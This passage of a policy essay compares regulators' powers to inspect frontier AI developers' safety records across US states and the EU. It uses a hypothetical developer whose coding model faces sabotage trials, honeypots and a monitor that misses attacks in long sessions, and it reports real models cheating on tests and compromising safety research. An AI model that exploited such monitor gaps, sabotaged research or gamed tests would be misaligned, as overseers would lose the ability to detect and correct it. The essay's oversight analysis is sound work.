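In return, the amended act adds a quarterly summary of risks from internal use and a specialised office, whose costs large developers must pay. From January the state will therefore routinely receive more documents but have a weaker right to ask for the records behind them. The Call Report evidence suggests that this is a poor exchange, because Tarn has little reason to improve its summaries if nobody can look at the logs.

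### Whether New York can demand the record anyway

The new office might recover some of the lost power by writing a rule. Section 1429 of the amended act authorises it to adopt regulations and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Examples include providing information after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols" and sending frameworks to the office, and the list is expressly open-ended.

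The office could probably use this clause to require that each summary list every test, the number of failures and the conditions in which they occurred, or that developers attach the full assessment, since either would still be reporting. A rule that let officials call for any record they liked, or read records in Tarn's offices, would be harder to defend because that is inspection. Tarn's lawyers would also point out that the legislature repealed an access clause, and would argue that an agency can't restore it by regulation. They could also argue that "may consider" only allows the office to think about new requirements, though that would be a strange thing for a clause to do.

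The Department of Financial Services also has general investigative powers. Under section 306 of the Financial Services Law, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2014), anyone the department's superintendent authorises to conduct a hearing or investigation can subpoena witnesses, question them under oath and require any records the superintendent considers relevant. Refusing without just cause is a misdemeanour. The department could use these powers to obtain the honeypot transcripts and trial logs, and to question the engineers who ran the trials.

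It is unclear whether the office can use the subpoena power in section 306 to investigate an AI developer's risks. The legislature put RAISE in the General Business Law, outside the statute that contains that power. Section 301, *Powers of the superintendent* (2014), recognises powers the superintendent receives from "any other law of this state", but its clause on investigations concerns consumers of financial products. Section 404, *Powers of the financial frauds and consumer protection unit*, lets the department investigate suspected misconduct under other laws that give the superintendent investigative or enforcement powers.

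RAISE does give the office one enforcement power, over registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it renews every two years, and paying its share of the office's costs. Nothing in the act lets the office refuse or withdraw a registration because a model is dangerous, so registration is not equivalent to a bank charter. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer for a missing or false statement. A section 306 subpoena seems least open to legal challenge in such a hearing, but it would also be least useful there, because the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts and contains nothing about risk. One of those contacts must receive the state's inquiries about the act, but the act does not require anyone to answer them.

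The attorney general is in a stronger position. Under RAISE, she can sue a large developer that fails to make a required filing, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for such cases on 17 November, a week after the Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets her issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business, though RAISE does not mention subpoenas. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the state's attorney general, subpoena records about matters within their jurisdiction.

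So both states may be able to obtain the unredacted record through an investigation, even though their AI laws don't give them a right to it. A subpoena can cover internal emails and test data as well as formal reports. It can also compel testimony, and a court can enforce it.

But it is a poor substitute for examination, mainly because an investigation needs a reason to begin. Bank examiners found hidden losses at well-rated banks that nobody had accused of anything. New York's attorney general would need to suspect a violation, and her main source of information about T3 would be Tarn's own summary. Tarn could also ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena, and that dispute could easily last longer than the thirteen weeks the safety case covers. By then Tarn might have replaced T3. Without a duty to keep the logs, it might also have deleted them before the subpoena arrived. The law firm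 Akerman concludes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois has tried to supply that mechanism through private auditors. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. For security, the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict what they copy or write down.

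The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act and does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so Tarn could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit may still be fairly broad, because the same section covers the quarterly summaries and bans misleading statements. An auditor who took that ban seriously would compare Tarn's 97% with the trial logs and discover what happened in the long sessions. One who did not could probably check only that each summary had gone out on time. The act asks for "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI safety because such audits are so new.

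The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the section's requirements, the reasons for them and the state of the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The act also gives both access to the report "upon request", but with the same redactions, so it seems to entitle them to a document they already have. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, likewise finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

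The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could try to subpoena it. The legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain such material somehow, since they exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in its possession from public records requests.

Illinois officials will therefore know more than New York's about whether somebody has checked Tarn's claims, but they will have no routine way to check the auditor. A bank supervisor in their position would receive a letter from the bank's accountants and never see a loan file. The arrangement could still work well if the auditors are good and developers expect them to look closely, and the state would not need to hire many specialists. But Tarn chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be less thorough.

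Independent audits may spread to federal law. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper mentions among the places where audits are under consideration. The draft is a text for comment and places no duties on developers. The state law SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act with weaker powers of access could leave regulators able to see less than they can now.

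### The European power to ask

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the bank model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the act makes it keep, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

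If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 101 allows fines for companies that refuse access, ignore a request or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It helps that the fines cover incomplete information, because a company with something to hide is likely to give an accurate but selective answer.

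These powers have two advantages over an American subpoena. The Commission can request information to check whether a company complies, without first suspecting that it does not, and refusing to answer is itself a violation. The powers are still narrower than a bank examiner's. Each request needs a stated purpose, the Commission normally conducts an evaluation only after a document request produces too little information, and neither article mentions questioning staff under oath or working inside the company's offices.

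Developers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a detailed report on it. The report must justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are similar to the defeaters in a safety case. Signatories update the report at least every six months for their most capable models and keep the supporting documentation for ten years. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

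The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks. If Tarn drew five of its 200 sabotage trials at random, the sample would have an 86% chance of containing none of the monitor's six misses. Five samples might show an official what a trial looks like, but requesting more could reveal the pattern in the long sessions.

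The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how readily the AI Office will use its powers or how companies will respond.

It is also unclear how far the act covers a model like T3. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The preamble excludes some models used purely for internal processes, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Tarn could argue that the act does not cover T3 until its release. If that is right, the law with the strongest power to demand records might not apply to internal use, which outsiders can see least. The states that require regular filings on internal use cannot easily ask for the material behind them.

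| Law | Developer publishes | Developer files in confidence | Developer must keep | Regulator can demand under the law itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; report with each release | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, by default every 3 months | Material blacked out of published documents, 5 years | Nothing beyond the required filings |
| New York RAISE, first text | Redacted safety protocol | Incident reports | Full protocol and test records, while the model is in use plus 5 years | Protocol, with only federally required redactions |
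| New York RAISE, as amended (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, but the office must agree to any other schedule | As in California | Nothing explicit; the office may add reporting requirements by rule |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, by default every 3 months | As in California; full audit report while the model is in use plus 5 years | Audit report, subject to the developer's redactions |
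| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries where necessary | Under the Code: unredacted framework and model reports | Under the Code: supporting documentation, 10 years | Any information needed to assess compliance; access to the model |

### Whether disclosure is enough

California's legislators deliberately left an inspection power out of SB 53. Their findings at the start of the law say that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. A law that makes everyone report to the same standard fixes that problem without the state having to write its own safety rules. The legislators expect transparency to "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", and they want to draw on the industry's expertise and avoid burdening smaller companies. They say safety will depend partly on developers taking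 care in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law. The state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public and others to draw their own conclusions, rather than judging which models are good or bad. When Anthropic proposed a national transparency law in July 2025, it made the related argument that methods for testing AI change within months, so a government standard that fixed them would soon be out of date.

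This is a reasonable position for models that anyone can use. If Tarn released T3 and exaggerated its safety, researchers and competitors could test the claim, and many of them would know more about AI than the state's officials do. The state would not have to store secrets that a thief might want, and its officials would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable without an agreed way to measure it.

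Disclosure works much less well for models used only inside a company. Nobody outside Tarn can buy or test T3, and both California and New York exempt the quarterly summaries from public records requests. The only outside readers are officials, who have no clear power to check what they read. The comparison with securities law also leaves out the powers to check what companies disclose. American companies publish their accounts, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can subpoena the records behind them, and a separate board inspects the auditors.

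Peter Wills argues for supervising frontier developers. Officials would routinely gather information about each company and judge what it needs to change, whether or not it has broken a published rule. Michael Bennett proposes dedicated continuous supervision, as American agencies do with the largest banks. The proposal described earlier for examiners inside AI developers is similar.

A team that already knew Tarn's systems could ask in the second week why one group's sessions never appeared in the monitor's logs, whereas an annual auditor might arrive after T3 had gone. Continuous supervision would also address Anthropic's point about standards going out of date, since a supervisor can ask about this month's tests without waiting for a regulation to change.

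This arrangement gives supervisors discretion, which one might use to press Tarn to delay a harmless model. Tarn would find an informal request from such a powerful official difficult to refuse or appeal. Engineers might also write down fewer of their doubts if they knew officials could read them, which would damage the record that supervision depends on. Requiring developers to document doubts and their reasons for dismissing them would help somewhat, but it would not ensure candor.

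These objections mostly concern what officials may order a company to do, and they have less force against letting officials see its records. A legislature could require developers to keep the records behind a filed summary and give its regulator a right to see any of them, without giving it any new power to delay or change a model. That would be a smaller step than either Wills or Bennett proposes, but it would go further than New York's first text, which opened the testing plan to the state and left the results with the company. Tarn would pay for some storage and an occasional search, and the state would not have to read anything until it had a question.

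## Writing the routine summary

Officials who mostly read summaries will get most of their questions from them, so a good summary helps an official tell when to ask for the full record. A clearly stated doubt is more helpful for this than a confident conclusion. California and New York require summaries of internal-use risk but leave the contents to the developer, so the most detailed guidance comes from researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with 23 experts and lists 28 criteria for published reports on chemical and biological tests. Delaney and colleagues propose standards for reports on internal use. Neither group was writing about two-page filings, but their work covers most of what such a filing needs.

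### What to include

The summary starts with the top claim and its scope: which model, who may use it, for what, with which permissions and until when. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that evaluators list what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial further training. An official can then tell that a filing has expired without waiting for the developer to announce it.

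The developer should report each safety threshold with the measured result and the margin between the two. A threshold means little if the developer chose it after seeing the result, so McCaslin and colleagues ask what evidence would have changed the conclusion and whether the developer committed to that in advance. The developer should also estimate the uncertainty in the margin. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, common ways of reporting benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models) can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

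A safety case may have dozens of assumptions, and listing them all would make the important ones hard to find. The developer should pick the one most likely to be wrong and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Delaney and colleagues similarly ask for the strongest counterarguments to a report's own conclusion. They expect that arguments based on a model's lack of some ability will weaken fastest as models improve, so an official should recheck a case that relies on such arguments fairly soon.

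Changes since the last filing should have their own entry, because regular readers look for them anyway. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an independent review of a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), focuses on what changed because the cards come out so often and this one is over 200 pages long. In the card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An official who saw only the word "low" would not know that the assessment had worsened.

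The summary should also include any unresolved dissent, preferably in the objector's own words and with management's reason for going ahead. If nobody objected, the developer should say so, since a blank space could also mean that nobody asked.

The summary should also say what the developer left out. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reader cannot otherwise distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They cite METR, which reported skipping some sabotage tests on GPT-5 because the model was too limited as an agent for the tests to matter. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), accepts that evaluators may withhold dangerous data, adversarial techniques and test questions that could leak into a model's training. There is good reason to keep such material out of public documents. In a confidential filing, the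 same concerns mostly support telling the regulator where the material is and letting it read the material there.

A named executive with the authority to stop the model's use should sign the summary. British defence projects already require a signature on the safety case report, and a law against false filings is easier to enforce if somebody has vouched for the contents.

The last part of the summary is an index of the full record, which lists each item's number, short description, date and custodian. It should include tests that the summary does not mention. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a similar public database, in which a reader can trace a headline score through five levels to the subset of questions and scoring rule behind it. They interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The policy staff had little time and wanted plain conclusions,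 while the technical readers wanted the test settings, so the database offers a plain view and a technical view of the same records.

### Tarn's summary

Tarn's safety case for T3 would fit in a short table. It has three thresholds, which Tarn set before testing. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a result might be from the true rate because of chance.

| Item | Tarn's entry |
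|---|---|
| Top claim and scope | For 13 weeks, Tarn's engineers can use T3 as a coding agent, with the permissions in record 3, without unacceptable risk that it will sabotage research or copy its weights out. Further training or new permissions end this claim. |
| Means | Threshold: T3 completes a hidden side task in at most 10% of attempts. Result: 2 of 100 (range 0.6% to 7%). |
| Motive | Threshold: no sabotage in honeypots. Result: 0 of 1,500 (range 0% to about 0.25%). T3 cheated on coding tests four times. |
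| Opportunity | Threshold: the monitor raises an alert within a day for at least 95% of sabotage attempts. Result: 194 of 200, or 97% (range 93.6% to 98.6%). In the 20 longest sessions, all over four hours: 14 of 20, or 70% (range 48% to 85%). |
| Weakest assumption | T3 could not tell the honeypots from real work. If it could, the motive result means little. |
| Changes since last filing | T3 replaces T2. The longest unattended session has gone from two hours to nine. The monitor is the same. |
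| Dissent | A monitoring engineer opposed unattended sessions of more than four hours. The head of research overruled her because only 3% of sessions run that long (record 17). |
| Left out | Controls on staff are in a separate annex. The monitor's instructions are available at Tarn's offices, in case T3 gains access to this filing. |
| Signatory | Dana Holt, head of safety, who can suspend T3. |
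| Index | 24 records, including the honeypot transcripts (8), the sabotage trials (12) and two tests that Tarn abandoned (20 and 21). |

An official could read this in five minutes and find several reasons to ask for more. The uncertainty in the monitor's measured rate is larger than its two-point margin, so the true rate could be below 95%. The monitor clearly missed its threshold in long sessions, and T3 now works in much longer sessions than its predecessor. Records 12 and 17 would be the obvious ones to request.

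The honeypot result is also weaker than it looks. If Tarn expected 40,000 sessions over the 13 weeks, a rate of 0.25% would mean 100 attempts at sabotage, and 1,200 sessions (3%) would run for more than four hours. Tarn could still defend its top claim, which needs only one of the three sub-claims to hold. But if it had to put these figures side by side, Tarn might well decide to limit sessions to four hours before filing.

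Two details in the table come from Delaney and colleagues. They want a separate confidential annex on controls against rogue employees, because a malicious insider could use a description of those controls as a guide. They also suggest that companies deciding what to black out consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

### A true but misleading version

Tarn could instead file this:

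> T3 met every safety threshold Tarn set for it. It never attempted sabotage in 1,500 tests that gave it an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Tarn's monitor caught 97% of simulated sabotage, above the 95% target. Research, security and monitoring staff took part in the decision to use T3. Further records are available on request.

Every sentence is accurate, but the 97% figure doesn't show what happened in the long sessions. The monitoring staff did take part in the decision, but one of them opposed it. The offer of further records is of little use without an index, because the official would have to guess which records exist.

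Real documents have similar problems, often without any sign of bad faith. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test of practical virology knowledge, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress towards a dangerous ability. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and the makers published their recommendation only afterwards, but a reader of the report would still have missed the improvement.

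Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The report's own figures showed that the model had improved, but they weren't enough to show that it had reached expert level.

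A developer can also disclose bad news where few people will notice it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, discusses a British government test included in Anthropic's card. In that test, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula criticizes Anthropic for putting this result under a reassuring headline, and it found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The changes entry in a standard summary would force developers to show such results prominently.

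### What developers' documents leave out

The reports that developers publish voluntarily show which parts of a summary they would find hardest to write. Reed and colleagues chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and checked them against 23 of the STREAM criteria. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and no report met the remaining seven. None of the three developers gave an example question, a full account of how testers had prompted the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the conclusion. The sample is small, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

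Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine topics. The average was 0.86. Limitations scored highest, at 1.30, while assumptions scored 0.56 and the evaluators' level of access to the model scored 0.35. The lowest score, 0.15, was for how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators. Four documents from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company that can write a thorough report doesn't always do so.

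Reuel and colleagues covered a much larger set of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the work, such as the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Many of these omissions are probably habit, since a leaderboard usually has room only for a score. The missing settings still matter, because when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

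*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most system cards for describing the model but leaving out the surrounding components, including access controls and the logging and retention of records. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four had their own system card. Tarn's case depends heavily on a monitor and a list of permissions, neither of which is part of the model, so a summary that covered only what the usual system card covers would leave out the entire opportunity sub-claim.

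### Evidence that firms shade what they file

Firms could omit information without meaning to mislead. To find out whether they deliberately understate risks, researchers need to compare filings with what was true, and banks' trading risk is a good case for this.

Large banks estimate how much their trading portfolios could lose in a day. The usual figure, the 99% value-at-risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators use it to set how much capital the bank must hold, so a bank that reports a lower figure can hold less. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which big American, European and Canadian banks lost more than their own figure. Their data cover 497 bank-quarters (one bank over one quarter) from 2002 to 2013.

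With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate figure should produce about 0.63 breaches however risky the bank is, because a riskier bank should report a bigger number. The average was slightly lower, at 0.54. But a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, and the pattern was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks understated their risk most when regulators most needed an accurate figure.

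Begley and colleagues tested whether those banks just had poor models that broke down in the crisis, when their capital was also falling. They used a rule that imposes closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements on banks with five or more breaches in a year. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty and has less to lose from another. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it, and model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between four breaches and five. The result is persuasive, although Begley and colleagues inferred managers' intentions from the banks' trading losses.

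Studies of banks' loan models support the same conclusion. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates of banks that shared syndicated loans. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loan records from a period when banks were switching to their own models at different times. The models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

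For an AI developer, a rival's launch or a promised release date might be the equivalent of low capital at a bank, so a regulator should probably trust summaries least at those times. The regulator would also find shading harder to detect than it is in banking, because a trading loss appears in the accounts the next day, whereas nobody may ever learn of an act of sabotage that Tarn's monitor missed.

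In medicine, we can directly compare what companies tell the public with what the regulator has on file. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative.

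A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the trials, when the true share was 51%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective, with an average effect size of 0.41 instead of the 0.31 in the FDA's data. (Effect size is the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the normal spread of patients' scores.) Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had turned them down. The drugs still did better than placebo, so the selection exaggerated a real benefit.

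The comparison was possible because the FDA had a list of the trials before anyone knew the results. A regulator would need a similar list to catch Tarn dropping an unfavourable test, so Tarn would have to log each safety test before running it. Companies would have to change their habits, since Reuel and colleagues included a field in their database for a link to a plan registered in advance, and it was empty in every entry.

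### Fixed fields or free narrative

Fixed fields make omissions visible. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports that sorting model documentation into set modules turned vague omissions into gaps that a reader could count. Governance items, such as incident reporting, had the most gaps. Clear instructions also seem to help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, gave companies more specific instructions than before and received longer and more standardised answers. With fixed questions, readers can also see when a company stops answering one. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in the previous edition but disclosed nothing under that heading in 2025.

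But developers can learn to score well on a form. If the form has a single box for the monitor's catch rate, Tarn could run 400 more trials in short sessions, catch every attempt and report 594 out of 600, or 99%, without improving the monitor. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this danger as "safetywashing", in which companies satisfy formal measures that do little for safety, and recommends tying disclosure to safety outcomes. Readers may also mistake a completed form for a good result. Reuel and colleagues caution that their completeness score does not measure rigour, and refuse to turn it into grades or rankings.

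A form also reflects the risks its designers had in mind, so one written for chatbots would have no box for how long a model works unattended. With a free narrative, Tarn could explain this new risk however it chose, but it could also write the misleading paragraph above.

The best design is probably a fixed set of headings, with the developer choosing the measures under each one. To make the summary harder to game, developers who report an average should also report the worst result for any sizeable group of trials. In Tarn's case, this would reveal the 70% result in the twenty longest sessions. Developers may reasonably object that some group will always look bad by chance. But if Tarn's six misses had fallen at random among the 200 trials, the odds of all six landing in the twenty longest sessions would be about one in two million.

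The other addition is a compulsory free-text question about any risk the rest of the form does not cover. It would be easy to answer badly, but an empty answer would at least be on record if something went wrong later. The regulator could use the good answers to update the form. Charnock and colleagues suggest some useful fields for internal models. One is whether the models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, which would have let an official comparing two quarters notice T3's nine-hour sessions at once. Another is the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews.

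### Whether it is too early for a standard form

Safety engineers have good reasons to dislike standard forms. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for AI safety cases were at an early stage and needed more research before best practice could be established. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have moved away from how other industries write safety cases. They object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit its own system and change with it. A regulator that set a form too early might make every company copy the same weak argument.

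The testing methods are also unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results, testing safeguards adversarially or handling the special problems of testing agents, all of which Tarn relies on.

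This is a strong objection to standardising the argument, but the summary proposed here standardises only the questions about it. Tarn argues from means, motive and opportunity, and another developer might argue entirely differently, but each argument has a weakest assumption and each developer knows whether anyone on its staff objected. McCaslin and colleagues make the same separation. Their standard covers how clearly developers report their tests, not whether the tests are any good, and they expect to revise this first version. They also point to CONSORT, a common checklist that medical researchers adopted for reporting clinical trials. Immature methods arguably make the entries on uncertainty and dissent more necessary, since an official has less reason to trust the headline figure.

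Catch rates from different companies are still not comparable, since one monitor may have faced cleverer attacks than another, or had minutes rather than a day to raise the alarm. Until testers agree on methods, officials should mainly compare each company with its own previous filings and avoid ranking companies by catch rate.

The changes entry could also cover decisions made during development, which Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases neglect. If Tarn trained its next model to reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read, the monitor would lose one of its main sources of evidence, and the regulator should learn of that decision before it receives the test results.

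Routine filings need not take much work. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer largely reaffirm its previous case when little has changed, updating only figures such as access counts and security incidents. They would require a new report within 14 days if a change undermined the case. But reaffirming could turn into mere copying, leading to the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe. A regulator could guard against this by requiring one new piece of evidence each quarter about the weakest assumption, even if the rest of the form stayed the same. For T3, that might be a new test of whether it can recognise a honeypot.

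## Deciding when to call for the full record

Tarn's summary gives an official several reasons to ask for the records behind it, but officials don't always ask. A regulator can leave the decision to officials' judgement or settle much of it beforehand in four ways. With a fixed calendar, it examines every developer at set intervals. With triggers, it names conditions in advance, such as an incident or a missing document, that lead it to examine the full record. With random selection, every filing has some chance of examination, however good it looks. In a horizontal examination, officials put one question to several companies at once.

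JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 show the risk of relying too much on judgement. The bank's supervisors had the power to see any record, a large team in the building and months of warnings, but they learned about the problem from the news.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion. A small team within it traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that they distorted the market, which earned him the nickname "London Whale". The bank lost about $6 billion. A US Senate subcommittee published a report on the losses in March 2013. Zeissler and Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E*, use that report to reconstruct what the OCC, the CIO's main regulator, knew at the time.

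The OCC required three kinds of monthly report on the CIO. The first, a management report, normally had a section on the CIO's performance. That section disappeared in January 2012 because the CIO had started its own management report, which the bank did not send to the OCC. The OCC noticed the gap but did not know about the new report and did not ask for the missing data. The second kind came from a group that checked the values traders put on their positions. The OCC received no such reports for February and March, when the traders were misstating those values to hide their losses. The third, a profit and loss report, did arrive, but it had no separate line for the derivatives portfolio.

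This may have been confusion as much as concealment. According to American Banker, when Senator Levin asked two former CIO executives who was responsible for sending the reports, neither could give a detailed answer.

OCC examiners also received direct warnings through daily notices when the CIO exceeded its risk limits. The CIO exceeded every limit that applied to it at some point in the first quarter. Common Dreams (2013), in a commentary on the Senate report, reports 330 breaches from January to April. A year earlier, the CIO had exceeded one limit for seven weeks, and the bank had attributed this to the credit derivatives. The OCC asked for clarification, received no further details and dropped the matter.

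Zeissler and Metrick found no clear explanation for the OCC's failure to follow up in 2011, which OCC staff called "one of our misses". One reason may be that the portfolio's name did not appear in anything the OCC received until 27 January 2012, partly because the CIO kept renaming and reorganising its portfolios. That same day, the CIO's finance chief told examiners that its risk-weighted assets, a measure used to set capital, would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion. The examiners took this to mean that the traders would sell off existing positions. In fact, Iksil had received approval the day before to add large new ones. The finance chief later said he hadn't known the traders' tactics.

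About 65 OCC employees worked at the bank and carried out roughly 60 examinations a year, each on one area of the business. But they had little reason to examine a portfolio they had never heard of. The examiner in charge learned about the Whale from news stories on 6 April. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), a JPMorgan spokesman told reporters four days later that regulators were fully aware of the trades, but the Senate subcommittee found this to be untrue.

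The OCC could have obtained the missing reports by asking for them. The portfolio lost $719 million in the first quarter, about an eighth of its final loss, so a request in February might have come in time to prevent most of the damage. By April it was probably too late, because the traders had already built the positions that kept losing money. The examiners might also have misread the reports. Even so, a rule requiring someone to follow up on a missing document within a week would have taken the OCC almost no effort.

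### Triggers that leave little to judgement

The OCC's experience suggests that a trigger should give an official a deadline, say five working days, to either request the relevant records or write down why not. The official keeps some discretion, but a superior can later read the reason, and "the bank did not reply" would look like a weak one.

A regulator reading Tarn's filings could set five triggers.

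| Trigger | Possible rule | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margin | The uncertainty range of a result includes the safety threshold | A developer that chose an easy threshold or left out its worst result |
| Capability jump | A key measure, such as the longest unattended session, at least doubles since the last filing | Abilities that no test measures, or that the model concealed |
| Incident | A model acts outside its permissions, or a control turns out to be off, whether or not anyone suffers harm | Incidents that nobody at the company notices |
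| Complaint | An employee or outsider supplies a specific claim that records could confirm | Problems whose only witnesses stay silent |
| Missing filing | A document, or a field within one, is absent or has become less detailed | Information the developer never had to file |

Tarn's honest summary for T3 would meet two of these conditions. The range for its monitor's catch rate includes the threshold, and its longest unattended session has more than quadrupled. The misleading version would meet neither, because it gives no range and no session lengths. But it would meet the last condition if the regulator had made those fields compulsory.

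Developers sometimes announce capability jumps themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for sophisticated autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). An official with on-demand access would want the test results and a list of which work stopped and, above all, which work continued.

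Complaints are useful because they can concern things that no form covers. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. A prosecutor might reasonably want more than a disputed complaint before opening a case. A regulator could require much less before requesting the full record, because a request is not an accusation and the record might settle the dispute in the company's favour.

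If examinations only followed complaints, Tarn would know that someone had complained as soon as an examiner arrived. The monitoring engineer who opposed long sessions would be the obvious suspect. Regular and random examinations protect her because the company cannot tell why the regulator came.

### The July 2026 incident

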